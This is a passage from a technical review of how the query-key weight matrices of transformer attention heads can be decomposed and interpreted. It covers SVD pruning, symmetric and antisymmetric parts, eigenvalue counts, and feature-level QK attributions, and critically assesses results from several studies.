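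On the IOI task the procedure removed 91.3% of the directions, and accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. On the pronoun task it removed 96.8%, and accuracy fell from 77% to 75%. On the years task it removed 95.2%, and the exact-match rate, apparently measured against the full model's own predictions, was only 33%, compared with 77% and 86% on the other two tasks. Many years are correct answers in this task, so a changed prediction is not necessarily wrong. But Ahmad and colleagues report no accuracy for it, and their description of the effect as minimal seems generous. The percentages also do not show how much of the pruning was in QK matrices.

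The experiment compares directions within the SVD but does not compare the SVD with other ways of splitting B. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that masks on fixed singular vectors may miss better directions. They also absorb the biases into B, so the enlarged matrix contains the key bias, which changes the singular vectors but has no effect on attention in GPT-2. Two versions of GPT-2 that behave identically could therefore yield different directions. Setting the key bias to zero before taking the SVD would prevent this.

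Sanyal and colleagues ask a broader question, namely how many of a head's terms real inputs use. A large singular value is not enough. If v_i · y is the same for every token, term i adds the same amount to all the scores of an attending token, and the softmax cancels it. They therefore run a small set of examples through the model, measure how much u_i · x and v_i · y vary across tokens, and score each term by

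σ_i × √(variance of u_i · x × variance of v_i · y)

For each head they keep the smallest set of terms that accounts for a chosen share of the total score. One of their seven models was RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer text model, which they tested on finding answers to questions in a passage. In its last four layers, keeping 90%, 80% and 70% of the total left an average of 49, 38 and 29 terms out of 64. Even with 29 terms, the model's F1 score, which measures how much its answers overlap with the correct ones, was 82.85, compared with 83.01 for the original model.

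The same 70% threshold lowered F1 far more when applied to other layers, to 77.06 for the first four and 52.23 for the middle four. Attention heads therefore have unused rank only in some layers. Truncating the layers that lose the most terms also doesn't always reduce performance the most. In the image classifier ViT-B, truncating the first three layers saved over three times as much computation as truncating layers 6 to 8, yet accuracy was only 0.7 percentage points lower.

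Singular values alone were a poor guide to which terms to keep. On a second question-answering dataset, Sanyal and colleagues truncated RoBERTa's middle layers using either their score or σ_i alone. F1 was 59.77 with their score and 20.73 with σ_i, even though ranking by σ_i kept about ten more terms per head. The Eckart–Young theorem guarantees that keeping the largest σ_i gives the best approximation to B when every direction counts equally, but the residual vectors of real tokens vary much more along some directions than others.

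However, their own score can lead the method to discard terms that affect where a head attends. If u_i · x is the same for every token but v_i · y varies, the score is zero, but the term still raises some tokens above others, just as a query bias does.

For models with RoPE, the decomposition is only approximate. In Llama-2-7B, truncating layers 8 to 11 raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, only from 5.47 to 5.58, whereas truncating layers 4 to 7 raised it to 8.11. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that B is a useful proxy even though the real comparison changes with distance. They also prove an error bound that does not grow with distance, but it assumes that the rotations still act in the head's original coordinates. Substituting the balanced factors would break this assumption and could change the scores even with every term kept.

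### What individual terms respond to

Ahmad and colleagues found three terms with different roles in head 9.6 of GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 6), one of the name movers in the IOI task. The first gives a very high score to the first token of the text and little or nothing to the rest. The seventh separates people from actions. In their examples, names scored +3.52 on average, and verbs such as "went" and "gave" −4.44. The twenty-eighth gives high scores to names in general, particularly at their first mention. "Kevin" scored 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second.

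The masks for these terms were 0.53, 0.64 and 0.97, so the term with the smallest singular value had the largest mask. This agrees with the finding that size alone is a poor guide to importance. The first term also shows that a large term can have little to do with the task. Ahmad and colleagues found similar first-token terms in other heads and tasks.

A term's plausible role does not show that the model depends on it. In head 9.1, which is active in the task about years, the thirty-first term gave its highest score to the relevant year in every prompt and had a mask of 1. The twenty-sixth did so in 90.9% of prompts, but its mask was almost zero, perhaps because the other terms made it redundant. In head 10.0, a term that Ahmad and colleagues describe as favouring the indirect object scored the correct name higher in 54–59% of cases, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

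Their most direct causal test used OV directions, not QK ones. On the pronoun task, they replaced the activity of gender-related directions with its average for the opposite gender. This switched 83.5% of the model's "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of its "she" predictions to "he". Both figures reached 100% when they also multiplied the relevant singular values by five. The directions can therefore control the pronoun when amplified enough, but at their natural strength they seem to account for only part of the model's choice.

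Inspecting terms by hand is slow and leaves room for wishful interpretation. Cho and colleagues instead labelled the top three singular vectors of every head in Llama 3.2-1B automatically. Their tool, AutoInterp, has a language model describe what activates a direction, then tests how well the description predicts which texts activate it. The F1 score combines the share of predicted texts that activate the direction with the share of activating texts that were correctly predicted. Random guessing would score 0.143.

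Some of the labels fit together well. In head 25 of layer 11, the second singular vector on the query side responds to words about festivals such as Christmas, with a score of 0.96. Its partner on the key side responds to months, holidays and seasonal events, with a score of 1.00. In a text about Halloween, the head attends from "pumpkin" to "Halloween", and this attention weakened when Cho and colleagues set the pair's singular value to zero. Other singular vectors of the same head received labels to do with location, so the name "Halloween head" would cover only part of its behaviour.

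Cho and colleagues point out that high scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because AutoInterp can produce plausible descriptions even of random directions. Their argument relies on the special place of singular vectors in the weights and on interventions like the one above. Many of the vectors scored zero, perhaps because they respond to something more abstract than particular words or do not correspond to any single property.

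In a further experiment that did not rely on labels, Cho and colleagues estimated how informative each of 800 words is by inserting it into 150 questions and measuring how far the model's answers moved from their average. More informative words had larger components along the top singular vectors, especially on the key side, which suggests that heads tend to draw on such words. Cho and colleagues also used each head's top pair of singular vectors to measure how similar two heads are. These similarities matched the heads' actual attention patterns only slightly, though the match was statistically significant. They suggest the match is weak because heads in different layers receive differently arranged inputs, a problem that decomposing each B on its own cannot solve.

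## Describing a head by its symmetric and antisymmetric parts

The SVD gives each head two sets of directions, one for attending tokens and one for attended tokens, and does not relate u_i to v_i. But queries and keys come from the same residual stream, so any vector can occur in either role. One can therefore also read B as comparing tokens in a shared space, and look at how the score changes when two tokens swap roles.

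Any square matrix splits in exactly one way into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

B = S + T, where S = (B + B^T)/2 and T = (B − B^T)/2

Transposing S leaves it unchanged, and transposing T reverses its sign, so

x^T S y = y^T S x and x^T T y = −y^T T x

Suppose x^T B y is 5 and y^T B x is 1. Then S contributes 3 to both, while T contributes 2 to the first and −2 to the second. S measures the mutual attraction or repulsion between the two tokens, and T measures the preference for one direction over the other. If x and y are the same vector, T's contribution equals its own negative, so it is zero. A token's score with itself therefore depends only on S. Both S and T are gauge-invariant because B is.

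Like the SVD, the eigenvectors of S turn the score into a sum of simple terms. A symmetric matrix has orthogonal eigenvectors p_i of length one with real eigenvalues λ_i, which gives

x^T S y = λ_1 (p_1 · x)(p_1 · y) + λ_2 (p_2 · x)(p_2 · y) + …

Each term now projects both tokens onto the same vector p_i, and its coefficient λ_i can be negative. If λ_i is positive, the term raises the attention score between tokens whose components along p_i have the same sign. If λ_i is negative, the term lowers the score for those pairs and raises it for pairs with opposite signs.

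The terms of T use pairs of orthogonal directions e_i and f_i, each with a positive strength τ_i:

x^T T y = τ_1 [(e_1 · x)(f_1 · y) − (f_1 · x)(e_1 · y)] + …

If e_1 stands for "pronoun" and f_1 for "name", the first term raises the score when a pronoun attends to a name and lowers it by the same amount when a name attends to a pronoun. Under a causal mask, only the later token can attend to the earlier one, so this term gives a higher score when the name comes before the pronoun than when it comes after.

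### A head that avoids repeats

Head 5 in layer 1 of GPT-2 small (L1H5, counting layers from zero) attends to words related to the current one but not to the current word itself. "Cat" attends to "dog" and "horse", and "red" to "blue" and "green", but a second "cat" attends neither to itself nor to the first "cat". When there is no related word, the head attends to the marker at the start of the text. An interpretability project described in a forum post traced this behaviour to the symmetric part of B.

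The project first replaced the output of each earlier component with its average to see which ones L1H5 relies on. The token embeddings and the first MLP mattered, but the position vectors and the first attention layer made almost no difference. To a good approximation, the head therefore receives the same vector every time a word occurs, so T is zero between repeats of a word as well as between a token and itself. For the same reason, one can compute a table of scores between vocabulary items without running the model on any text. In the row for "red", the highest scores go to variants of "green", "blue", "yellow" and "white", and none of them go to variants of "red". A clustering algorithm applied to the scores among 3,000 common English tokens found groups of related words.

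S alone reproduced both the attraction between related words and the low scores for repeats. T had little effect on the pattern, even though its largest singular value is 1.35, compared with 1.86 for S.

The forum post attributes the avoidance of repeats to the negative eigenvalues of S, and a short calculation shows why the head needs some. Suppose "cat", with vector x, gives "dog", with vector y, a higher score than it gives itself, and "dog" does the same in return. Adding the two inequalities cancels T and leaves 2 x^T S y > x^T S x + y^T S y, or equivalently

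(x − y)^T S (x − y) < 0

Two words can each attend more to the other than to themselves only if their vectors differ along at least one eigenvector of S with a negative eigenvalue.

For example, let S = diag(1, −0.5), and represent "red" as (1, 1) and "blue" as (1, −1). The first coordinate marks both words as colours, and the second distinguishes them. The score of "red" with itself is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and its score with "blue" is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

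The project also tested steering by multiplying all the negative eigenvalues by a factor α and recomputing the table from S alone. As α fell from 1.1 to 0 and then to −0.5, the scores of words with themselves rose, and related words still attracted one another. In the two-colour example, "red" scores 1 with both words at α = 0. At α = −0.5, it scores 1.25 with itself and 0.75 with the other colour.

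The rise in self-scores is weak evidence for the explanation, because the same edit would be expected to raise them in any head. A token's score with itself is the sum of the terms λ_i (p_i · x)², so shrinking the negative eigenvalues toward zero can never lower it. The groups of related words also survived, which is more informative. But the test only changed a table of scores, and the post does not report how the same edit affects the model's predictions.

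### Every head has as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones

In September 2026 O'Desky published a theorem that S has exactly d_h positive eigenvalues, d_h negative ones and d − 2d_h that are zero, if the pair (W_Q x, W_K x) can take every possible value as x varies. Almost all query and key matrices meet this condition when d_h is at most half of d. In GPT-2 small the numbers are 64, 64 and 640. The forum post counted 33 negative eigenvalues among the 64 largest in absolute value, and suggested that this was the structural basis of the behaviour. The theorem rules this out, because almost every head has equally many negative and positive eigenvalues.

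A simple identity makes the result less surprising. For any query q and key k,

q · k = |q + k|²/4 − |q − k|²/4

A token's score with itself is the dot product of its query and key, so it equals one sum of d_h squares minus another, for any weights the head learns.

The first of the two steps in O'Desky's proof shows that S has at most d_h positive and at most d_h negative eigenvalues. Because B has rank at most d_h, Bx = 0 on a subspace of dimension at least d − d_h, and x^T S x = x^T B x = 0 for every x in it. On the space spanned by the eigenvectors of S with positive eigenvalues, x^T S x is positive except at x = 0. The two spaces therefore share only the zero vector, so their dimensions add up to at most d, which leaves at most d_h positive eigenvalues. The same argument applies to the negative eigenvalues.

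The second step shows that S has rank 2d_h. Suppose that S x = 0. Then for every y,

(W_Q x) · (W_K y) + (W_K x) · (W_Q y) = 0

By the theorem's condition, there is a y such that W_K y = W_Q x and W_Q y = W_K x. For this y the equation becomes |W_Q x|² + |W_K x|² = 0, so W_Q x and W_K x are both zero. These are 2d_h independent conditions on x, so S has exactly 2d_h non-zero eigenvalues. At most d_h are positive and at most d_h are negative, so there are exactly d_h of each.

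The smallest possible example shows how little the count reveals. Let d = 2 and d_h = 1, with W_Q = (1, 0) and W_K = (1, 0.1). Then

B = [[1, 0.1], [0, 0]] and S = [[1, 0.05], [0.05, 0]]

The eigenvalues of S are (1 ± √1.01)/2, or about 1.0025 and −0.0025. Half of them are negative, yet almost all this head does is match tokens by their first coordinate. A token's score with itself is negative only if its second coordinate has the opposite sign to the first and is more than ten times as large in magnitude.

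### What the sizes of the eigenvalues add

In the example, the negative eigenvalue is tiny because the query and key directions are almost parallel. For any head with d_h = 1, B can be written as h u v^T, where u and v are unit vectors and h is positive. If t is the cosine of the angle between u and v, the eigenvalues of S are h(1 + t)/2 and −h(1 − t)/2. They have equal sizes when the two directions are perpendicular, and the negative one is much larger in size when the directions are nearly opposite. The sizes can therefore distinguish heads that have the same count, but unlike the count, they depend on how lengths are measured in the residual stream.

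For larger heads, O'Desky compares sizes by sorting the positive eigenvalues and the absolute values of the negative ones, then matching them in order, largest with largest. The squared norm of B, which is the sum of its squared entries, then divides into four shares: the antisymmetric part, the matched portion of S, the positive excess and the negative excess. In the example, these are about 0.5%, 0.5%, 99% and 0%.

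O'Desky surveyed 9,512 heads in fourteen decoder-only models and sorted them by their excesses. If the excesses make up more than 2% of the squared norm of S, the head counts as positive-leaning or negative-leaning, depending on which excess is larger. Otherwise it counts as balanced. Of all the heads, 57.4% lean positive, 14.1% lean negative and 28.5% are balanced. The mix varies between models. In OPT-125m, 79.2% of heads lean positive, compared with 23.2% in BLOOM-7B1. In GPT-2 small, 36.8% lean positive, 29.2% lean negative and 34.0% are balanced.

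These labels can overstate the contrast. In trained heads, the sorted negative eigenvalues are roughly proportional to the positive ones. If they were exactly proportional, a head would count as positive-leaning once its negative eigenvalues were less than about 82% as large as its positive ones. For the median head in each model, the excesses are only about 2–5% of the squared norm of S. So most heads combine strong attraction along some directions with nearly as much repulsion along others.

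Of L1H5's 64 largest eigenvalues, 33 are negative, which is close to an even split, so the head does not look unusual on this evidence. Its distinctive behaviour probably comes from how its eigenvectors match tokens, with the shared meaning of related words lying along positive directions and their differences along negative ones. O'Desky likewise considers the new measures useful for classifying heads, but not enough to identify what a head computes.

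### What the training objective predicts

The relative size of S and T may depend on how a model is trained. Encoder-only models such as BERT are trained to fill in hidden words from the rest of the text, while decoder-only models such as GPT-2 are trained to predict the next token from the earlier ones. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, argue that the first kind of training makes B symmetric and the second makes it directional.

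Their derivation starts from the score x_i^T B x_j that token i gives to token j, leaving out the softmax. Its derivative with respect to B is the matrix x_i x_j^T, so each pair of tokens adds a multiple β_ij of this matrix to B during training. The number β_ij reflects how much a higher score from i to j would have improved the prediction at i. In an encoder, each token can help to predict the other, so the pair contributes

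β_ij x_i x_j^T + β_ji x_j x_i^T

The symmetric part of this sum is proportional to β_ij + β_ji and its antisymmetric part to β_ij − β_ji, so the sum is symmetric if β_ij = β_ji. In a decoder, only the later token can attend to the earlier one, so the second term is missing and nothing cancels the antisymmetric part of the first.

The argument for encoders depends on β_ij and β_ji having the same sign and similar sizes, which Saponati and colleagues assume. BERT-style training also predicts only 15–30% of the tokens at a time, and by their own estimate only about 25% of the updates have this symmetric structure. A further approximation concerns the gauge. Training changes W_Q and W_K, not B itself. If G is the sum of all the contributions β_ij x_i x_j^T, the resulting change in B is proportional to

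W_Q^T W_Q G + G W_K^T W_K

Saponati and colleagues treat the update to B as proportional to G. But the update also depends on W_Q^T W_Q and W_K^T W_K, which vary with the choice of gauge, so two equivalent heads can receive different updates to B from the same text.

For decoders, they predict that B will develop more unusually long columns than unusually long rows. A long column means that one coordinate of the attended token strongly influences the scores. Their proof relies on most tokens serving as context more often than as targets, and on columns growing faster than rows when a token serves as context. The second claim applies only to rows whose coordinate varies less than average across tokens. For the other rows, the same formula gives the opposite result.

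They then scored many pretrained models. The symmetry score is positive if S outweighs T and negative if T outweighs S. The directionality score compares the total length of the unusually long rows with that of the unusually long columns, and is negative when the columns have the larger total. Each score is the median over a model's layers.

| Model | Type | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
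| BERT-base | encoder | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-base | encoder | 0.49 | −0.12 |
| BERT-tiny | encoder | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| ModernBERT-base | encoder | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | decoder | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| LLaMA2-13B | decoder | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | decoder | 0.00 | −0.58 |

Most encoders are clearly more symmetric than most decoders, but ModernBERT is barely more symmetric than GPT-2. The directionality results are less consistent. BERT-tiny, an encoder, has one of the most column-dominated scores, and the published table lists LLaMA3-8B twice, at −0.65 and at 0.01.

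The directionality score also does not measure T. The rows of an antisymmetric matrix are its columns with the signs reversed, so each row has the same length as the matching column, and a purely antisymmetric B would score zero, just as a purely symmetric one would. The score also depends on the coordinates of the residual stream. Rotations of the whole stream that leave a model's predictions unchanged preserve the symmetry score, but they can change which rows and columns are long.

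Saponati and colleagues also trained encoders that started with W_K equal to W_Q, which makes B symmetric. With four layers and Wikipedia text, the final loss was 0.812 instead of 0.984, and the model reached the ordinary model's final loss in 73% fewer epochs. With twelve layers, it needed 20% fewer epochs on Wikipedia and 35% fewer on a larger web dataset, but no fewer on a small set of online comments. The experiment does not isolate the effect of symmetry, because setting W_K equal to W_Q also makes x^T B x = |W_Q x|², which is never negative, so the model starts with no repulsion. A symmetric start with eigenvalues of both signs would separate the two effects.

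### Whether decoders are symmetric too

O'Desky's survey measures a head's symmetry by the share of the squared norm of B that lies in S. For random query and key matrices this share averages 1/2 + 1/(2d), or 0.5007 in GPT-2 small, so a head counts as more symmetric than random even if S is only slightly larger than T. Between 76% and 99% of the heads in each of the fourteen models meet this criterion. This need not contradict the picture above, even though all the models are decoders.

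The two sets of results are compatible once they are in the same units. Saponati and colleagues define their score as twice the difference between the squared norms of S and T, divided by the squared norm of B. They also state that it runs from −1 to 1, which holds only without the factor of two. If they computed the score without that factor, GPT-2's 0.15 corresponds to a symmetric share of 57.5% and BERT-base's 0.51 to 75.5%. If they included it, the shares are about 54% and 63%. Either way, both models lean towards symmetry, BERT much more than GPT-2. A low average score is consistent with a large majority of heads having a symmetric share just above one half.

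The two studies also measure different matrices. O'Desky examines each head separately, while Saponati and colleagues add up the QK matrices of all the heads in a layer before computing the score. No head uses that sum, and adding the matrices can hide the structure of individual heads. If two heads have opposite symmetric parts and the same antisymmetric part, their sum is purely antisymmetric, however symmetric each head is. A score of 0.00 for Mistral-7B therefore does not show that its individual heads lack symmetry. For models with RoPE, O'Desky's figures describe only the comparison between a query and a key at distance zero.

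The cancellation argument applies only to encoders, so it does not explain why decoders lean towards symmetry, which O'Desky lists as unexplained. The individual updates may be part of the explanation. If c is the cosine of the angle between x_i and x_j, the symmetric share of x_i x_j^T is (1 + c²)/2, which is never below one half and reaches one when a token attends to itself. This would favour S wherever tokens attend to similar tokens, though a sum of many such updates need not lean towards symmetry even if each update does.

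### Editing one part to reduce hallucination

If S and T have different functions, changing S should affect a model differently from changing T. Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026), in *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation*, tested this on vision-language models, which generate text about images and sometimes mention objects that are not there. They suspected that the strongest terms of B encode general expectations about which things occur together, and that these expectations can override what the image shows.

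Their main edit removes the one to three largest SVD terms of B from every head in the middle third of the layers. One variant removes only the largest eigenvalue terms of S, and a second removes only the largest singular terms of T. The second variant removes twice as many terms because the singular values of an antisymmetric matrix come in equal pairs. The table gives the scores on CHAIR, which measures how often captions mention objects that are not in the image. Lower scores are better.

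| Model | Unedited | B edited | S edited | T edited | Random terms of B removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.44 | 28.56 | 29.53 | 31.60 | 31.33 |
| InternVL3-8B | 33.81 | 33.23 | 33.43 | 33.98 | 33.97 |
| Pixtral-12B | 34.14 | 33.81 | 34.10 | 35.09 | 34.00 |

Editing S achieved about two thirds of the full edit's improvement in Qwen and InternVL, but very little of it in Pixtral. Editing T made hallucination slightly worse in all three models. It also reduced Qwen's score on a general test of multimodal knowledge from 51.56 to 49.44, so T still seems to matter for other tasks. In Qwen, editing either B or S increased attention to the image in later, unedited layers by about 0.4 percentage points, while editing T did not.

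The average improvement of 4.0% from the full edit comes mostly from Qwen, which improved by about 9%, while the other two models improved by between 1% and 2%. Tiwari and colleagues also chose the number of terms for each model by trying several on the same measure. The evidence that S is responsible for the effect is therefore reasonably good for Qwen and weak for the other two models. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that the edit also ignores rotary position encoding.

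Another difficulty is that any edit to S also changes T. Tiwari and colleagues change only the query weights, because several heads share each key matrix. This can remove an SVD term exactly, because the term's right singular vector lies in the row space of the key matrix. An eigenvector p of S generally lies partly outside that space, so the query update removes approximately λ p p_K^T instead of λ p p^T, where p_K is the projection of p onto the row space. The matrix λ p p_K^T is not symmetric, so removing it changes T as well as S. Changing the keys as well would not solve the problem. In a head that satisfies the condition of O'Desky's theorem, subtracting λ p p^T from B raises its rank to d_h + 1, and no pair of query and key matrices with d_h rows can produce a matrix of that rank.

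## Describing a head by the features present in its tokens

The SVD and the split into S and T give a head the same terms whatever text the model reads. Real tokens fill the residual stream unevenly, though, which is why Sanyal and colleagues found singular values alone a poor guide to the terms that matter. Another approach leaves B whole and splits the residual vectors instead. Suppose x is a sum of feature directions f_i with strengths a_i, and y is a sum of feature directions g_j with strengths b_j. Because the score is bilinear,

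x^T B y = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j f_i^T B g_j

The number f_i^T B g_j measures how strongly the head links feature i in the attending token with feature j in the attended one. A gauge transformation M changes W_Q and W_K but neither B nor the residual stream, so every term of this sum, not only the total, is gauge-invariant. The terms are also unchanged by a rotation R of the whole residual stream, which turns f_i into R f_i, g_j into R g_j and B into R B R^T.

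The earlier example, with B = diag(3, 1), x = (1, 2) and y = (1, 1), had a score of 5. Suppose the model stores three features in these two dimensions: "title" as (1, 1), "first name" as (1, −1) and "relative" as (0, 1). The attending token "Aunt" is a title and a relative, which gives (1, 2). The attended token "Sally" is a first name plus twice "relative", which gives (1, 1). The terms are

| | first name, strength 1 | relative, strength 2 |
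|---|---|---|
| title, strength 1 | 2 | 2 |
| relative, strength 1 | −1 | 2 |

They add up to 5. With the original weights, "title" produces the query (1, 1) and "first name" produces the key (3, −1). With the sheared weights, they produce (1, 0) and (2, −1), and the dot product is 2 in both cases.

We cannot tell from the vector y which features produced it. The vector (1, 1) is also the direction of "title", so a method that prefers few active features would describe "Sally" as a title. The table would then have a single column with entries 4 and 1, which also add up to 5. The table therefore still depends on the choice of features, although it no longer depends on the choice of weights.

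### QK attributions

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, were among the first to explain attention with learned features. Kamath and colleagues developed the idea furthest, and call the terms of the sum QK attributions. They take their features from sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rewrite each residual vector as a sum of a few of them. The rewriting is never exact, so it also has a constant bias c and an error e that differs from token to token:

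x = Σ_i a_i f_i + c + e

Substituting this decomposition for both x and y in x^T B y gives a term for each pairing of a feature, bias or error on the query side with one on the key side. These terms sum exactly to the score once any normalisation step is replaced by a linear approximation for the given prompt. Kamath and colleagues list the terms by size, with a description of each feature. As with ordinary biases, the softmax cancels the terms with the bias c on the key side but not those with c on the query side. In some heads the query-side bias interacts with features for names, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is.

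The list explains a head's attention to one token, but a model has many heads, and most do not matter for a given answer. Kamath and colleagues find the relevant ones with attribution graphs, in which the nodes are features and an edge measures the influence of one feature on a later one. Anthropic's earlier graphs treated the attention weights as fixed numbers. For the "Aunt Sally" text, such a graph showed only that the model said "Sally" because it had attended to "Sally". The new graphs record how much of each edge passes through each head. For a source feature with direction v_s and strength a_s, and a target feature with direction v_t and strength a_t, this "head loading" is

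a_s a_t (v_t^T W_O W_V v_s) × (attention weight from the target's position to the source's)

It contains only the OV matrix and an attention weight, so it is gauge-invariant too.

Information can also pass through a chain of several heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoid this growth by placing features at every layer, so that each edge spans one layer. With this approach, influence through the MLPs is no longer linear, and an edge may apply only to the prompt being analysed.

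In one of Kamath and colleagues' cases, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Two groups of heads attend from the colour word to "banana". The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the scores of one group, the concordance heads, and lowers those of the other, the discordance heads. The pair "red" and "banana" does the reverse. Depending on which group attends, the model activates features for plausible properties or for discordant statements, and these lead to the answer. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out a banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this.

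To test this, they weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of these heads only. Attention to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23 by pairing a feature for numbers five apart with a feature for "5". The feature pairs' contributions to the attention score are mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads, and the eigenvalues of B follow the same pattern. Since B and its symmetric part S have the same trace, the difference should also be visible in S.

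A head may need more than one pair of directions. When a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later reaches "Aunt Mary", the relevant heads match "Mary" with "token after Mary". They also match the feature "name of aunt or uncle" with itself, while the cross terms are weak. The table of these interactions has two strong entries on its diagonal and little elsewhere, so its rank is at least two and no single term (u · x)(v · y) can reproduce it.

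*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) offers a partial check from another group, which further trained a model to make its attention sparse. On a prompt about opposites, five key–query pairs carried 80% of the influence of "large" features on the answer "small". The paper describes its results as agreeing with those of Kamath and colleagues on a similar prompt, but the agreement is loose. Kamath and colleagues changed the answer mainly by suppressing "opposite" features in the queries, whereas in the sparse model such features act mostly through the keys.

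Kamath and colleagues name several gaps besides the competition between tokens, which attributions for one token do not capture. They have no automatic way to find the important negative terms. They leave the effect of position on induction for future work. They could show that the model attends to the option marked "correct answer" in a multiple-choice question, but error terms hid how it had recognised the answer.

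Luger and colleagues add that examples do not establish a rule. They studied a head that attends from the last three digits of a year to the initial "1", which the tokeniser splits off. The attributions paired "current token is 1" with a feature for those three digits, as expected of a head that handles all years from 1000 to 1999. When they tested each year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

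### Tables of all feature pairs

One could look for general rules by tabulating f_i^T B g_j for every pair of features in the dictionary, without running the model. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) sets out such a table for each head. Because each attention weight in the softmax also depends on the other scores, the paper classifies features by the attention weights that the scores would produce, not by the scores themselves.

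A forum post reports tables for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with a public dictionary of about 16,000 features per layer. Each head has more than 250 million pairs. Among the 31 strongest in one head, 15 match a feature with itself, all positively, and the other 16 match two different features, all negatively. Many come in groups of four, such as this one:

| | key: LaTeX commands | key: conjunctions |
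|---|---|---|
| query: LaTeX commands | 0.286 | −0.285 |
| query: conjunctions | −0.273 | 0.271 |

The second row of the table is almost exactly −0.95 times the first, so the table is approximately rank one and its four entries reflect a single distinction, with the two features at opposite ends. This distinction may take two features because strengths in a sparse autoencoder are usually non-negative, so a direction that the model uses with both signs needs two dictionary entries. A single SVD term would cover both ends. Many other pairs in the post make little sense, and the analysis leaves out rotary position encoding.

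In *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Wynrow and Sharkey (2024) pointed out a more basic problem with tables of this kind. An entry does not show how strong the two features usually are, or whether they ever occur in the same text. A model might even place the query of one feature close to the key of another because the two never occur together, which would save space without doing harm.

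To address this, they learned which pairs matter. They trained two dictionaries of 2,400 features for each of three layers of GPT-2 small, one to produce the queries of all 12 heads and one to produce the keys. The main training loss compared the resulting attention weights with the model's own. Much of the variation in queries and keys affects only scores that the softmax maps to near-zero weights, so a dictionary trained to reproduce the vectors themselves would waste capacity on it.

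This loss does not fix the gauge of the reconstructed queries and keys. Wynrow and Sharkey added two losses to stop the dictionaries from learning an arbitrary rotation and to stabilise early training. One pairs the reconstructed keys with the model's original queries, and the other pairs the reconstructed queries with the original keys. A change of gauge M in the reconstructions then changes the attention weights, because the original queries or keys do not contain the inverse that would cancel it. The added losses exclude any invertible M, not only rotations, so they tie the dictionaries to whichever gauge the model's weights are in. The final table does not depend on this gauge, because each entry is the product of a query-side and a key-side direction, in which M cancels.

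They then multiplied every entry of the table by a mask and trained the masks to be mostly zero while still reproducing the attention weights. Of about 69 million entries per layer, between 25,000 and 51,000 remained. This reduction overstates the method's success, because 80–95% of the features never became active and removing their entries had no effect on the attention weights. The masks still removed 80–90% of the pairs of active features.

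On the IOI task, the strongest pair in a known name-moving head joined a key feature for names with a query feature that fired on words such as prepositions and conjunctions. Another query feature fired on titles and linked to the same names, so at least two query features lead the head to attend to names. Many of the other pairs were hard to interpret, and Wynrow and Sharkey thought their dictionaries were probably not optimally trained.

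### Contrasts in place of a dictionary

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do without a dictionary. They choose a property in advance and compare pairs of tokens that match on it with pairs that do not. For each query q they take a key k⁺ that matches and a key k⁻ that does not match but is otherwise comparable. They average the matrix q k^T over many examples of each kind and subtract:

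ΔC = E[q (k⁺)^T] − E[q (k⁻)^T]

Here E stands for the average. Anything that affects both kinds of pair equally cancels out. The trace of q k^T is q · k, so the trace of ΔC is how much a match raises the score on average, before the division by √d_h.

Lee and colleagues then take the SVD of ΔC, a matrix with only d_h rows and columns. They estimate the property's rank as the smallest number of singular values whose squares add up to at least 99% of the total for all the singular values. The corresponding left singular vectors span the property's subspace among the queries, and the right ones span its subspace among the keys.

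They first tried this on a task whose answer they knew. A single head receives 16 vectors, each of which contains two hidden codes, one of ten labels and some noise. A further vector, the selector, contains the two codes of one of the 16, and the head must find that one and report its label. In one version the codes are lists of r_1 and r_2 random signs. If a matrix A_1 places the first code in the 16 vectors and a matrix D_1 places it in the selector, then

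ΔC = W_Q D_1 (E[z z^T] − E[z z'^T]) A_1^T W_K^T

where z is the selector's code and z' is one that differs from it. For random signs, the bracket is a multiple of the identity matrix. The rank of ΔC is therefore r_1 if the head preserves the whole code.

The method recovered the right ranks as long as the two codes fitted into the head's dimensions. To test the recovered subspaces, Lee and colleagues swapped the parts of the correct vector's key and another vector's key that lay in them. Swapping the parts for both codes moved all the attention to the other vector. Swapping the parts in random subspaces of the same size moved much less attention, except when the codes nearly filled the head.

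When r_1 + r_2 exceeded d_h, the head stored the codes in superposition and the estimated ranks were wrong. A table of f_i^T B g_j for the codes' coordinates showed coordinates of one code interacting with those of the other. In the version of the task with continuous codes, the head compared each coordinate separately, so a code with three coordinates was three features. Even when d_h was large enough for both codes, the method returned such a code as one three-dimensional feature, because the contrast had defined it that way.

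Lee and colleagues also applied the method to filter heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. These heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. In Llama, each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, had rank one. Swapping the keys' components in the resulting five-dimensional subspace moved much of the attention to an item of another category, though some stayed on the original item. Swapping components in a random subspace moved far less.

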